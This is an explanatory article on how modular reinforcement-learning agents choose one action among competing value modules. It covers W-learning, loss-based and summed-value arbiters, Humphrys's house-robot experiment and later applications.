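# Arbitration among value modules in modular and decomposed reinforcement learning

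## Several learners in one body: the problem of choosing an action

Modular reinforcement learning builds an agent from several smaller learners that share one body. Each learner has its own reward, perhaps for finding food or avoiding predators, and each would steer the body differently on its own. But the body can do only one thing at a time, so some part of the agent must choose an action at every step. Humphrys (1996), in *Action Selection methods using Reinforcement Learning*, used the term "action selection" only for this problem of choosing between conflicting goals, not for the easier problem of finding good actions for a single goal. Researchers have proposed rules for making this choice since the early 1990s and still disagree about which is best.

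### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error from a numerical reward. At each time step, the agent observes a state, which is the information it has about its situation, and takes an action. It then receives a reward and enters a new state. Nobody tells the agent which action was right. A policy is a rule that picks an action in every state, and training aims to find one that collects a lot of reward over the long run.

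The usual measure of "the long run" is the total discounted reward, counted from the present step t:

R = r_t + γ r_{t+1} + γ² r_{t+2} + …

Here γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward's value once for each step it lies in the future. The lower γ is, the less weight the agent gives to distant rewards. Humphrys set γ to 0.6 in his experiments, so a reward of 10 five steps away counted for about 0.78. With γ at 0.9, it would count for about 5.9.

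A Q-value, written Q(s, a), is the total discounted reward a learner expects if the agent takes action a in state s and then follows a given policy. If the estimates are accurate and that policy is the best one, the agent needs no further planning and can take the action with the largest Q-value in its current state.

Two standard methods for learning Q-values part ways over what happens "afterwards". Chris Watkins introduced Q-learning in his Cambridge thesis of 1989, and Gavin Rummery and Mahesan Niranjan, also at Cambridge, described the method now known as Sarsa in 1994. Suppose the agent was in state s, took action a, received reward r and arrived in state s′. The updates are:

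Q-learning: Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max_b Q(s′, b) − Q(s, a) ]

Sarsa: Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how far one experience moves the old estimate. In Q-learning, b runs over all the actions available in s′, and the update uses the best of them. In Sarsa, a′ is the action the agent actually takes in s′. (The name spells out the ingredients: s, a, r, s′, a′.)

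Suppose the old estimate is 5, the reward is 0, γ is 0.9 and α is 0.5, and the next state offers one action worth 8 and another worth 2. If the agent takes the action worth 2, Q-learning still uses the 8 in its update and raises the estimate to 6.1, while Sarsa uses the 2 and lowers it to 3.4.

A standard demonstration puts the agent on a grid beside a cliff, where each step gives a reward of −1 and a fall gives −100. The agent moves at random a tenth of the time to keep exploring. Q-learning learns the values of the shortest path, which runs along the edge, so the agent sometimes falls off when it moves at random. Sarsa's estimates include the effect of those random moves, so the agent takes a longer path away from the edge. The Sarsa agent collects more reward during training, although Q-learning has the correct values for the best path.

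Watkins and Peter Dayan proved in 1992 that Q-learning with a lookup table converges on the optimal values, given a suitable learning rate and an agent that keeps trying every action in every state. The agent can otherwise choose its actions in any way, so when it contains several learners, each can learn from actions that another one chose. But the update formula uses the maximum value over the next actions, which is the right value only if the learner's own best action comes next. With several learners in one body, the agent often takes a different action.

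### Modules and the arbiter

A module is a learner inside the agent. Module i has its own reward r_i and its own Q-values Q_i(s, a), which estimate how good each action is. It updates these Q-values by one of the rules above. The arbiter is the rule or learned component that turns the modules' estimates or suggestions into one action. It can be a single line of arithmetic or a trained neural network. Other names are common. Humphrys called the modules "agents" and the arbiter a "switch", and some authors call modules "behaviours".

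Researchers usually divide an agent this way to keep the learning problem small. Humphrys's test case was an imaginary house robot in a grid of rooms. It had to vacuum up dirt, empty its bag, recharge at a plug, follow strangers, keep out of the family's way and put out fires. Its state consisted of eight features, such as the direction of the nearest smoke, with 1.2 million possible combinations, and it had nine actions. The usual baseline in this field is a single learner, an undivided agent trained on one overall reward. Here it would need a table of 10.8 million Q-values, or about 40 megabytes, which was impractical on his machine. A module for dirt needs to know only where the nearest dirt is and whether the bag is full, so it has 20 states and 180 Q-values.

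A second reason is that the rewards for separate modules are easier to write. A single learner needs one formula that weighs fires, dust and strangers against one another, and such formulas go wrong easily. Humphrys mentions accidentally designing one under which the best policy was to jump in and out of the plug non-stop. The reward for a dirt module is hard to get wrong, since it is 1 for picking up dirt and 0 otherwise. In a modular agent, though, the arbiter, or whoever sets the sizes of the modules' rewards, still has to weigh dust against fire.

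Some systems called "modular" fall outside this definition. Ring and Schaul's *Q-error as a Selection Mechanism in Modular Reinforcement-Learning Systems* sorts such systems by what limits each module. A module may have only one goal, receive only some of the observations, cover only one region of the world, or be too weak to learn the whole task. Their own system, SERL, is built around the last limitation. All its modules learn from the same reward, and each also predicts the size of its own error. The agent normally follows the module whose value estimate minus its predicted error is highest. Two linear modules together quickly solved a tiny puzzle that a single one cannot solve.

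When two SERL modules disagree, at least one has a wrong estimate, and better learning would end the disagreement. A food module and a safety module, however, can favour opposite actions even when both have perfectly accurate estimates, because they are estimating different things. Only this second kind of disagreement raises the full problem of arbitration, and more training does not resolve it.

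### Interrupting goals and shared actions

The difficulty of arbitration depends a good deal on how the goals are arranged in time. Some tasks fall into stages, as when a robot arm must reach one position and then another. Each stage has a clear end, and the arbiter must determine which stage comes next. Tham and Prager (1994), in *A MODULAR Q-LEARNING ARCHITECTURE FOR MANIPULATOR TASK DECOMPOSITION*, trained a simulated two-link arm on composite tasks of this kind, with individual skills competing for control. Ring and Schaul note that in systems with subgoals, a module that takes control generally keeps it until it reaches its subgoal.

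The house robot's goals have no such order. They run in parallel and interrupt each other, and several never end, because people keep walking through the house and leaving dirt. The robot can only partly satisfy each goal. Humphrys found that it behaved best when it interleaved its goals, partly serving one on the way to another, rather than ranking them strictly. The arbiter therefore has to choose again at every step, with no signal that one goal is finished and the next can start. According to *Multi-Module Reinforcement Learning*, a chapter of Humphrys's thesis, most earlier researchers avoided this situation by either designing the decomposition by hand or picking subtasks with termination conditions.

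The modules may or may not share a set of actions, and this limits which arbiters are possible. All the house robot's modules choose among the same nine moves: eight compass directions and staying put. If the fire module proposes going north, the dirt module already has a Q-value for going north and can immediately calculate how much expected reward it would lose. If one module instead learned with wheel commands and another with arm movements, the first would have no Q-values for the second's actions. It could only observe the reward and new state that follow when the agent takes the second module's action, and learn from them over time. The summed-value rule, which adds the modules' Q-values for each action, therefore requires modules to share actions. W-learning, which chooses the action of the module with the most to lose, also works when modules have different actions.

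Arbiters also differ in what they receive. A module may send only its preferred action, that action with a number for its urgency, or its Q-values for every action in the current state. Humphrys saw a trade-off between how much the modules send and how complicated the arbiter must be. If they send very little, the arbiter has to learn for itself when to follow each module. If they send more, it can simply select the largest number.

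### Before 1995

Robots with several controllers in one body are older than modular reinforcement learning. In 1986 Rodney Brooks, at MIT, described a mobile robot run by layers, each of which linked sensors to motors directly. One layer kept the robot from hitting things and another made it wander. Higher layers could suppress the signals of lower ones. The robot did not learn, and Brooks set the connections between layers by hand, so he decided in advance which layer would take priority.

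Marvin Minsky's *The Society of Mind*, published the same year, described the human mind as a collection of simple agents, none of them intelligent alone. Humphrys took his use of the word "agent" from it. Minsky also proposed that the longer an agent's subordinates are in conflict, the weaker that agent becomes against its own rivals, until something else takes over. This is a kind of arbitration rule, but it is far too imprecise to program.

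Humphrys wrote that the models of action selection from ethology, the study of animal behaviour, were typically too vague to turn into algorithms. Those that could be turned into algorithms required weighted sums of many quantities, which the designer adjusted until the results seemed fair. He thought reinforcement learning could supply those numbers automatically, because a module that has learned its goal already has a value for each action.

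The first learning modules were mostly used for tasks with subgoals. In the 1991 chapter *Scaling Reinforcement Learning Techniques via Modularity*, each module learns one subgoal of a larger task, which makes it easier to credit a success to the part of the system responsible. Satinder Singh's compositional Q-learning followed in 1992, and Tham and Prager extended it to more general rewards and to agents with more than one actuator.

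Steven Whitehead, Jonas Karlsson and Josh Tenenberg developed modular Q-learning at the University of Rochester to handle goals that are active at the same time. Their method, published in 1993, gave each goal its own Q-learner with its own small state space and merged the learners' values at every step. In the same year, Long-Ji Lin proposed that the arbiter should itself be a Q-learner. Humphrys described W-learning in a 1995 Cambridge technical report. The thesis that grew from it, *Action Selection methods using Reinforcement Learning* (Humphrys, 1997), presented the approach as a decentralised model of mind in which selfish behaviours compete.

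Most of this work aimed at better robots and simulated animals. Researchers in AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, are interested in such agents because of shard theory, which Quintin Pope and Alex Turner set out in a 2022 post on the AI Alignment Forum. According to CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a notice from the Berkeley research centre where Turner was a postdoctoral researcher, they analyse human values as "shards", influences on decisions that past reinforcement built up and that certain contexts activate. For example, a person whose jokes have made a friend smile becomes inclined to seek such moments when the friend is around. The overview *Shard Theory* applies the idea to reinforcement-learning agents in general, including humans. If the theory is right, a trained agent may contain several competing drives that nobody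 put there on purpose, and its behaviour depends on how conflicts between them are resolved. Pope and Turner describe this as a kind of bidding but do not specify the rule. In a modular agent the drives are explicit, so a researcher can inspect each module's values, change the arbiter and measure which drive prevails. The analogy is loose, though, since shards would form inside one learner under one stream of reinforcement, while a designer builds modules separately and gives each its own reward.

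### Three modules and three actions

A small invented case is enough to set the arbitration rules against each other. Take a robot built to live like a small foraging animal, with one module for food, one for safety and one for tending its nest. It can do one of three things. Action X is to cross open ground to a rich feeding patch, Y is to go back to the burrow, and Z is to forage along the hedge beside the burrow. In the current state the modules hold these Q-values:

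| Module | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food | 10 | 1 | 5 |
| Safety | 2 | 8 | 5 |
| Nest | 2 | 8 | 5 |

All three modules share the same actions, and for now we treat their values as being in the same units, which is a large assumption. Food's best action is X. Safety and Nest assign the same value to every action, and Y is best for both. Z is the second-best action for every module. The rules that researchers have proposed for choosing the agent's action select different ones here, even when every number in the table is known and correct.

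## Obeying the module with the most to lose

One way to choose an action from the three-module table is to compare the modules' losses. If the robot goes back to its burrow, Food gets 1 instead of 10, a loss of 9. If it crosses to the feeding patch, Safety and Nest each get 2 instead of 8, a loss of 6. Food has the most to lose, so the robot obeys Food and crosses to the feeding patch (action X). Humphrys built W-learning on this comparison. The hard part is determining a module's loss when that module has no information about the others.

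### Why the modules need no overall reward

W-learning grew out of Long-Ji Lin's hierarchical Q-learning, in which a trained switch learns from an overall reward which module to obey. Humphrys examined what such a switch had learned for the house robot. When dirt was visible, it picked the dirt module, which would add a good amount to the overall reward. Otherwise, when the plug was visible, it picked the plug module, which would add less. He realised that the modules' own Q-values already contained this information, which the switch had needed a great deal of training to rediscover.

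A module's learned Q-values rank its actions and also give the sizes of the gaps between them. A single learner uses only the ranking, because no other module competes with it. In one of his illustrations, a module is in a state where every action is worth about 2.5, so it loses almost nothing by giving way. In another state its best action is worth 4.10 and its worst 0.03, so it could lose a lot if another module controls the body.

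Each module submits its preferred action and a number W for the current state, and the arbiter simply executes the action with the largest W. The agent needs no overall reward, but the sizes of the modules' own rewards still determine how much influence each module has.

A module could set W to the Q-value of its preferred action, which gives the highest-value rule, or to the gap between the Q-values of its best and worst actions. It could also use the number of standard deviations by which its best action beats its average one, but with only two actions this doesn't reflect the size of the gap. The better of two unequal values is always exactly one standard deviation above their mean, whether they differ by 0.01 or 100.

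Humphrys objects that all three ignore the competition. A module need not compete for a state in which the current leader's action already suits it. In the table, Nest loses 6 when the robot obeys Food and nothing when it obeys Safety, since Safety and Nest both prefer Y. A good W for Nest would therefore depend on which of the two is leading.

So W has to change with experience, and he first considered two simple schemes that fail. If modules raise W whenever the agent ignores them, all the W-values grow without limit. If the obeyed module lowers its W instead, its W keeps dropping until another module has the highest value, and this repeats forever.

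### The W-learning update

In W-learning, W is an estimate of a loss, so it settles at a finite value. Each time step goes as follows:

1. The agent observes state s. Each module i has a preferred action a_i, the one with its largest Q-value, and a stored value W_i(s).
2. The arbiter finds the module k with the largest W-value, the leader, and executes a_k.
3. The agent arrives in state s′, and each module i receives its own reward r_i.
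4. Every module except the leader updates its W-value:

W_i(s) ← (1 − α) W_i(s) + α [ Q_i(s, a_i) − ( r_i + γ max_b Q_i(s′, b) ) ],  for i ≠ k

The square brackets hold the return the module predicted if the agent obeyed it, minus the return it got when the agent obeyed the leader. The second term is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the new state. Humphrys set the learning rate α to 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on over successive updates, which makes W_i(s) the average of the losses so far.

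Suppose the foraging robot obeys Food and crosses the open ground, with γ at 0.6. Safety's value for going home was 8. Crossing gives Safety a reward of −1 for the exposure and leads to a state whose best action is worth 5 to it, so its actual return is −1 + 0.6 × 5 = 2. The loss is 8 − 2 = 6, which becomes W for Safety.

The update never uses Safety's own Q-value for crossing the open ground, so W-learning works for modules that do not share actions. This also saves memory, because the module stores one number per state rather than a Q-value for each of the other modules' actions. One weakness is that the actual return includes max_b Q_i(s′, b), so W depends on Q-learning's assumption that the module's own best action comes next.

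The modules learn their Q-values first and their W-values afterwards. In Humphrys's experiments, the agent obeyed a random module at each step while the modules learned their Q-values, so that every module could learn from the results of all the actions. If somebody later adds or removes a module, the others keep their Q-values and only have to relearn their W-values.

### Why the leader does not update

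The method fails without the exception for the leader. When the agent obeys a module, that module gets on average what it predicted, so its loss is zero. If it updated like the others, its W would shrink towards 0 while theirs approached positive numbers. One of them would overtake it, start to shrink in turn, and lose the lead, so the contest would never settle. Humphrys therefore freezes the leader's W-value, and the other modules have to exceed it to take the lead.

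Because the leader's W-value is frozen, each new leader needs a higher W-value than the one before. Each state has finitely many expected losses, one for each pair of modules, so the lead must eventually stop changing. The final leader, module k, earlier suffered a larger loss under another leader than any loss it now causes. Each state has its own contest, so the modules end up dividing the state space between them.

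The drawback of freezing is that nothing corrects a leader whose W-value is too high. This can happen because of a bad starting value, which Humphrys avoids by starting all W-values at zero or below, or because of bad luck. Suppose a hawk attacks on Safety's first crossing, and the reward is −6 instead of −1. The return is −6 + 3 = −3, and the loss is 8 − (−3) = 11. Safety takes the lead with a W of 11 and sends the robot home. Food loses 9 each time, so its W settles at 9 and never catches up. Safety keeps control of this state because of a single hawk, although its typical loss is only 6.

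His remedy is to pick the leader randomly at first, favouring modules with high W-values. The agent obeys module k with probability proportional to e^(W_k/T), where T is a temperature that starts high and falls. Early on, every module spends some time out of the lead and averages several samples. As T falls, the choice narrows to the module with the highest W.

### When modules see only part of the state

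Limiting a module's senses to what its own reward depends on harms its W-values but not its Q-values. For example, the fire module has a single state for smoke to the south-west, even though the dirt module may be heading south-west in some situations and the opposite way in others. The fire module's W-value for that state averages its losses across all these situations, weighted by how often each occurs.

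Suppose the dirt module agrees with the fire module half the time, when the fire module loses nothing by not being obeyed, and opposes it the other half, when the fire module loses 0.2. The fire module's W is the average of these losses, 0.1, in both cases. If the dirt module's W is 0.15, the dirt module wins even when the two conflict, although the fire module would lose more.

When a module senses only part of the state, its W-values can also fall below zero, which proved useful in a smaller test world. An ant lives on a 10 by 10 grid with a nest, four pieces of food and a wandering predator, and it can carry one piece of food at a time. The food module senses the direction of food and whether the ant is carrying any, but it does not sense the nest. Once the ant has food, the food module can get no more reward until the ant drops it at the nest, and it cannot learn the way there. When the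 nest module is in control, the outcome is better than the food module predicted, so the food module's W-values become negative and it stops competing for control. When the ant delivers the food, the food module takes over again.

The ant therefore forages competently even though neither module has learned the whole task. In the collection of modules that Humphrys found best at gathering food, the food module won about 49% of the states, the nest module 35% and the predator module 16%. The food and nest modules had 29 states between them (20 and 9), while a single module with the same senses would have needed 180.

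### Negotiated W-learning

Modules that share their actions can calculate their losses directly from their Q-values. Negotiated W-learning uses this to run the whole contest afresh at every time step:

```
observe state s
k := a module picked at random;  W_k := 0
repeat
    for every module i other than k:
        W_i := Q_i(s, a_i) − Q_i(s, a_k)
    j := the module with the largest of these W_i
    if W_j > W_k then k := j
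    else stop
execute a_k
```

On the three-module table, suppose Food starts as leader and proposes X. Safety and Nest would each lose 6, which is more than Food's starting W of 0, so one of them takes over, say Safety, and proposes Y. Nest loses nothing, but Food would lose 9, which is more than Safety's W of 6, so Food returns to the lead with a W of 9. Safety and Nest would still lose only 6 each, so Food keeps the lead and the robot takes X. If Safety or Nest starts, Food takes over after one round and the robot again takes X.

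Despite its name, the method learns nothing. The agent discards the W-values after each step. The method also avoids the averaging problem, because each module calculates its loss for the agent's exact current situation. The contest can take at most one more round than there are modules. In about 40,000 steps of the house robot, which had eight modules, 68% of the contests took two rounds, 30% took three, and none took more than five.

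### The pure rule, and what the walk misses

Negotiated W-learning walks from one leader to the next and stops at the first whose loss nobody can beat. It considers only actions that some module prefers. With shared actions an agent can skip the walk and choose the action whose largest loss, over all the modules, is smallest:

min over a of max over i of [ Q_i(s, a_i) − Q_i(s, a) ]

Humphrys called this the pure form of "Minimize the Worst Unhappiness". In the three-module table, the largest loss is 6 under X, 9 under Y and 5 under Z, where Food loses 5 and the other two modules lose 3 each. The robot therefore chooses Z and forages along the hedge, although Z is no module's first choice.

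The walk can also stop in a bad place. One of his examples has four modules, which prefer actions 1 to 4 in that order:

| Module | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 | Action 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.99 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.99 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| D | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 1 |

If D starts, C loses the most (0.5) and takes over with action 3, under which no module loses more than 0.3, so the walk ends there. If A starts, B would lose 1 and takes over with action 2. A now loses 1 as well, but that equals B's W-value, so B stays in charge. The pure rule picks action 3 whichever module starts. Humphrys concluded that when actions are shared, the walk has no advantage over the pure rule, except perhaps when there are too many actions to check. When actions are not shared, the agent cannot calculate the pure rule, and W-learning approximates it.

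The philosopher John Rawls proposed a closely related rule, judging a society by how its worst-off members fare. An agent following it would choose the action with the highest minimum Q-value across modules. That also gives Z here, since the worst-off module gets 5 under Z, 2 under X and 1 under Y. But a module whose Q-values are all very low would then decide every choice, even where it has almost nothing to gain, a problem that comparing losses avoids.

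None of the loss rules considers how many modules an action hurts. Under X, Safety and Nest together lose 12 so that Food can avoid losing 9, and X still beats Y because the rule compares each module's loss with Food's separately. Humphrys defended this by arguing that a state that is critical for one module is usually ordinary for the rest, so obeying the worst-affected module does little harm to the others. That seems reasonable for dust and fire, but much less so for Safety and Nest, whose interests coincide exactly in the table. A designer could easily build such a pair by accident.

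### The highest-value rule

The highest-value rule is simpler than all of these because it has no W-values to learn. The agent obeys the module whose best action has the largest Q-value. On the three-module table, the largest Q-value is Food's 10, so the rule picks X.

Adding 6 to all of Safety's values makes them 8, 14 and 11. The largest value is now Safety's 14, so the highest-value rule picks Y. The loss rules make the same choices as before, because Y is still Safety's best action and X is still 6 worse. A constant like this appears whenever a module collects a fixed reward on every step, whatever the agent does. With γ at 0.6, a bonus of 2.4 per step adds 2.4 / (1 − 0.6) = 6 to every Q-value. Humphrys calculates that a module with rewards of 1.5 and 1.1 has the same W-values as one with rewards of 0.4 and 0. The highest-value rule treats the two modules differently.

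The house robot's family module is of this kind. It earns its reward on every step when the robot is not in a family member's way, which is nearly every step, so its Q-values should be about 2.5 times that reward almost everywhere. When Humphrys used a search to choose the reward sizes, this module's reward was 0.08 under the highest-value rule, compared with 0.67 under W-learning on partial states and 0.74 under Negotiated W-learning. He does not comment on the difference, but a larger reward under the highest-value rule would probably have put the family module in charge most of the time.

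He criticized the highest-value rule for its lack of opportunism. Suppose module 1 values two actions at 1.1 and 1, and module 2 values them at 0 and 0.9. The highest-value rule picks the first action, for a total of 1.1, although the second would give 1.9. The loss rules pick the second action, because module 1 loses only 0.1 by it, while module 2 would lose 0.9 by the first. Raising module 2's rewards would make the highest-value rule pick the second action too. But if the modules' roles are reversed in another state, the same change makes things worse there, so no choice of reward sizes works for both states.

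### The House Robot experiment

Humphrys compared the methods in the simulated house, a 15 by 15 grid with three entrances and two internal walls. The layout changes every 700 steps. People cross the house at random and drop dirt, up to five pieces at a time. A fire starts with a probability of 1 in 70 at each step and then spreads. The robot senses the directions of nearby things but not their distances, and it can detect only smoke through walls.

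He scored the robot with one overall reward. It gave 1 point for picking up dirt, 5 for putting out a fire and 0.1 for reaching the plug. It took away 1 point for getting in a family member's way, 0.1 for each step with an unseen stranger or a fire in the house, and a further 0.5 while a fire was large.

Besides the modules for dirt, the plug, strangers, family and fire, the modular agents had three that Humphrys designed to head for open space, follow walls and identify people. Each of the eight modules learned from a reward between 0 and 1 for its own event, not from the overall reward, and only the sizes of these rewards were left to set. A genetic algorithm searched for good combinations of sizes separately for each arbitration method, keeping and recombining the best of 60 candidates over 30 generations. It scored each candidate by the overall reward over 20,000 steps.

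The single learner, and the switch in hierarchical Q-learning, learned from the overall reward directly. For these two Humphrys used neural networks instead of tables and adjusted the networks by hand. He also wrote programs with a strict order of priorities. The best of them dealt with fire first, then people, then a full bag, and only then dirt. These were the best scores:

| Method | Values a lookup table would need | Points per 100 steps |
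|---|---|---|
| Single learner | 10,800,000 | 6.285 |
| Hand-written program | none | 8.612 |
| W-learning, partial states | 1,600 | 13.446 |
| Hierarchical Q-learning | 9,601,440 | 13.641 |
| W-learning, full states | 9,601,440 | 14.871 |
| Highest-value rule | 1,440 | 15.313 |
| Negotiated W-learning | 1,440 | 18.212 |

The cleanest comparison is between Negotiated W-learning and W-learning on partial states. They use the same modules, search and basic rule, and differ mainly in how accurately each module measures its loss. Negotiated W-learning, which measures it more accurately, scored about a third higher. This is decent evidence that averaging over unseen differences between states hurts performance considerably.

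The figure for full states is harder to interpret. Each module used a neural network to estimate W from all eight features of the state. A network cannot keep the leader's W-value fixed, because every update for another state changes it. Humphrys therefore had the agent obey modules at random while they learned their W-values, so each W became the average loss over all possible leaders rather than the loss under the actual one. He thought gradually narrowing the choice would have worked better.

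Surprisingly, the highest-value rule beat both forms of W-learning, although it cannot handle the opportunism example. Humphrys's explanation is that such cases are rare in this house. Nearly every module's policy is to move towards or away from something, so two actions that are almost equally good for one module are usually moves in similar directions, which makes them similar for the other modules too. The explanation is plausible, but he offered it after seeing the result and did not test it in a world where opportunism is more useful. He said the house was too simple to separate the two approaches properly.

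The comparison also favours the methods that went through the genetic search. Each of them had up to 1,800 tries at the overall score, whereas one person tuned the single learner and the hierarchical learner by hand. Taking the best of many noisy results also inflates the winner's score, and the thesis gives only a single best score for each method, so readers cannot tell how much of a gap of one or two points is luck. Humphrys conceded that the search looks unfair, but argued that he needed it only to put all the methods on one scale, and that in practice a designer could watch the robot and strengthen whichever module it was neglecting.

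With those caveats, the experiment shows that an agent storing 1,440 numbers, with no trained arbiter, can do well on a task where a 1990s neural network trained on the overall reward failed. The result comes from one simulated house with one scoring formula, so it cannot be used to rank the arbitration rules in general. He also never ran two important rules: the pure worst-loss rule, which he expected to be the best, and the summed-value rule, which he expected to do worse. His case against adding up the modules' values rests on constructed examples.

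The thesis gives more detail on how the modules divided the work. In the best agent that used W-learning on partial states, the search gave the plug module a reward of only 0.01, too small for it to win often. The robot reached the plug anyway, because the open-space module kept bringing it back through the middle of the rooms. The identification module had a sizeable reward of 0.54 but hardly ever won. The stranger module also sends the robot towards unidentified people, since they may turn out to be strangers, so the identification module's W-values were negative in seven of the eight directions. In the remaining direction the two modules' roles were reversed, and Humphrys could not say why. Judged by their influence on behaviour, the drives to recharge and to identify people would have seemed almost absent, although the robot did both.

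### Later uses

The longest-running use of W-learning has been in traffic-light control, at Trinity College Dublin. In 2009 Ivana Dusparic and Vinny Cahill published Distributed W-Learning, in which each junction has an agent with several goals, such as keeping general traffic moving and giving priority to buses. The agent also learns how its signals affect its neighbours' goals. It multiplies the neighbours' W-values by a coefficient between 0 and 1, then obeys the goal with the largest resulting value, whether its own or a neighbour's. At 0 the agent ignores its neighbours, and at 1 it gives their losses the same weight as its own. The designer can fix the coefficient or let the agent learn it.

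In the traffic simulation, the method did better than fixed-time signals and a simple adaptive controller under a range of traffic loads, and cooperation between junctions helped. The comparison included only ordinary traffic controllers, so it gives little evidence about whether another arbiter would have done as well.

Tables of W-values become impractical in large state spaces, as Humphrys had already found with the house robot. In *Deep W-Networks* (2022), Jernej Hribar, Luke Hackett and Dusparic gave each objective two neural networks, one for its Q-values and one for its W-values, and otherwise kept the logic of W-learning. They tested the method on two standard multi-objective problems. In deep sea treasure, the trade-off is between the value of a treasure and the time a submarine takes to reach it. In a version of mountain car, an underpowered car must climb a hill while limiting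 penalties such as the one for time.

They reported that Deep W-Networks beat a deep Q-network, a single learner with a neural network, and that they found the Pareto front in both problems, meaning the set of trade-offs in which no objective can improve without another getting worse. Both tasks have a clear end and only a few objectives, unlike a house in which people keep leaving dirt. The objectives in each task also share the same actions, and each Q-network has the whole state as its input. The agent could therefore calculate every loss directly from the Q-values and apply the pure worst-loss rule without W-networks, as Humphrys had recommended for shared actions. W-networks would be more useful where the modules have different actions, which neither benchmark tests.

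In 2024 Juan Rosero, Nicolás Cardozo and Dusparic applied the method to a web server that changes its own configuration while it runs. Deep W-Networks optimized several performance goals at once. They did about as well as a deep Q-network and a simple trial-and-error rule, and better on some measures. The main gain was that the designers did not have to merge the goals into one formula with fixed weights, the same advantage Humphrys had claimed for the house robot.

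## Adding up the modules' values

The loss rules compare one module's loss with another's, but they never add losses together. The summed-value rule does add. For each action, the arbiter totals the Q-values that the modules assign to it, and the agent executes the action with the largest total:

max over a of Σ_i Q_i(s, a)

On the three-module table, crossing to the feeding patch (X) totals 10 + 2 + 2 = 14, going back to the burrow (Y) totals 1 + 8 + 8 = 17, and foraging along the hedge (Z) totals 15, so the robot goes back to the burrow. Food has the strongest preference, because it would get 9 more from X than from Y. But Safety and Nest would each get 6 more from Y than from X, and their combined 12 outweighs Food's 9. W-learning chose X and the pure worst-loss rule chose Z, so the three rules choose three different actions from the same table.

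Adding up losses gives the same choice as adding up values. The total loss under action a is Σ_i Q_i(s, a_i) − Σ_i Q_i(s, a). The first sum is the same for every action, so the action with the smallest total loss has the largest total value. (In the table, the total losses are 12, 9 and 11.) Adding a constant to all of one module's values therefore never changes the choice, although it can under the highest-value rule. Multiplying a module's rewards can change the choice. For example, if Food's rewards were a third larger, X would tie with Y.

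The rule requires modules to share actions. For modules that do not, Humphrys devised an approximation called Collective W-learning. A module's W-value is the total loss to all the other modules while the agent obeys it, and the agent obeys the module with the lowest W-value. Only the obeyed module's W-value changes, so the agent has to obey each module for a while before its W-value is informative. Humphrys thought the method would fail for modules that sense only part of the state, though he did not test it. For example, the plug module's W-value for "plug to the south-west" would average the other modules' losses over every arrangement of dirt, people and smoke, and would give almost no information about the losses in the present one.

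### Greatest mass and nearest neighbour

Whitehead, Karlsson and Tenenberg, who introduced modular Q-learning in 1993, used two rules for merging their modules, which they called "greatest mass" and "nearest neighbour". Humphrys identified the first as the summed-value rule and the second as the highest-value rule.

The names make sense when each module is trying to reach one object and all the objects carry the same reward. Discounting gives a closer object a higher value, so the largest single Q-value belongs to the module with the nearest object. Suppose one piece of food lies three steps to the west and three pieces lie together five steps to the east. Each piece has its own module and a reward of 1, and γ is 0.9. The western module's Q-value for a step west is 0.81, and each eastern module's Q-value for a step east is 0.66, so nearest neighbour selects the step west.

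Greatest mass also counts what each module would get from the other direction. A step west totals 0.81 + 3 × 0.53 = 2.40, and a step east totals 0.66 + 3 × 0.66 = 2.62, so the agent goes east. That is the better choice here, because collecting the eastern pieces first and then the western one gives a discounted total of 2.25, against 1.86 for the opposite order. But the 2.62 estimate is too high, because each module's value assumes that the agent heads straight for that module's own object.

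In the Rochester scheme, an inactive goal became active at random, competed until the agent fulfilled it, and then became inactive again. The number of terms in the sum therefore changed over time. A single learner would have had to learn what to do for every combination of active goals (1,024 for ten goals), while the modular agent left inactive goals out of the sum. Karlsson argued in his 1997 thesis that a modular agent learns faster and with less memory than a single learner, though its policy is suboptimal. The Rochester group never tried Humphrys's main candidate, a rule based on the worst loss, so their comparison leaves it out.

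Other researchers added up preferences without learning them. In Rosenblatt's DAMN architecture for mobile robots (1995), each behaviour voted for or against every action, and the robot took the action with the largest weighted total. The designer set the votes and weights by hand. Rosenblatt suggested changing the weights as the robot's situation changed, but had no automatic way to set them.

### Why the total can be exact

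The main argument for summing is mathematical. Suppose that the overall reward at each step is the sum of the modules' rewards, r = r_1 + r_2 + … + r_n. Let π be the policy of the whole agent, and let Q_i^π(s, a) be the total discounted reward that module i receives if the agent takes action a now and follows π afterwards:

Q_i^π(s, a) = E_π [ r_{i,t} + γ r_{i,t+1} + γ² r_{i,t+2} + … ]

E_π stands for the average over everything that can happen under π. The average of a sum always equals the sum of the averages, a property called linearity of expectation, so the modules' values can be added inside the brackets:

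Σ_i Q_i^π(s, a) = E_π [ Σ_i r_{i,t} + γ Σ_i r_{i,t+1} + γ² Σ_i r_{i,t+2} + … ] = Q^π(s, a)

The right-hand side is the value that a single learner with the overall reward would assign to the same action under the same policy. Linearity holds even when the modules' rewards depend on one another. For example, the hawk may both trigger a penalty in the Safety module and prevent the Food module's reward for a meal, but the modules' values still add up to the overall value.

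Suppose Safety's reward for crossing open ground is −2 on this step and −2 on the next, and Food's reward is 10 on the step after that. With γ = 0.9, Safety's value for setting out is −2 − 1.8 = −3.8 and Food's is 0.81 × 10 = 8.1. Their sum is 4.3, the same value a single learner would calculate from the rewards −2, −2 and 10.

All the modules must evaluate the same policy. Suppose Food's value is for crossing all the way, while Safety's is for turning back after one step. Food's value is still 8.1, but Safety's is now −2, so the total is 6.1. No policy can achieve that total. Crossing gives 4.3, and turning back gives −2.

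The modules must also share a discount factor. If Food uses a discount factor of 0.9 and Safety uses 0.5, the sum of their values is not the value of the overall reward under either factor.

### Sarsa modules under a summing arbiter

Russell and Zimdars (2003), in *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, used this identity to build agents in which an arbiter applies the summed-value rule. They showed that the agent reaches the globally best policy if every module learns by Sarsa. It does not if the modules use Q-learning, because each module then updates its values as if its own best action came next, which may not be the one the agent takes.

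One line of algebra explains the Sarsa result. Every module updates from the same action a′, the one the whole agent actually takes next. Adding up all the modules' updates gives:

Σ_i Q_i(s, a) ← Σ_i Q_i(s, a) + α [ Σ_i r_i + γ Σ_i Q_i(s′, a′) − Σ_i Q_i(s, a) ]

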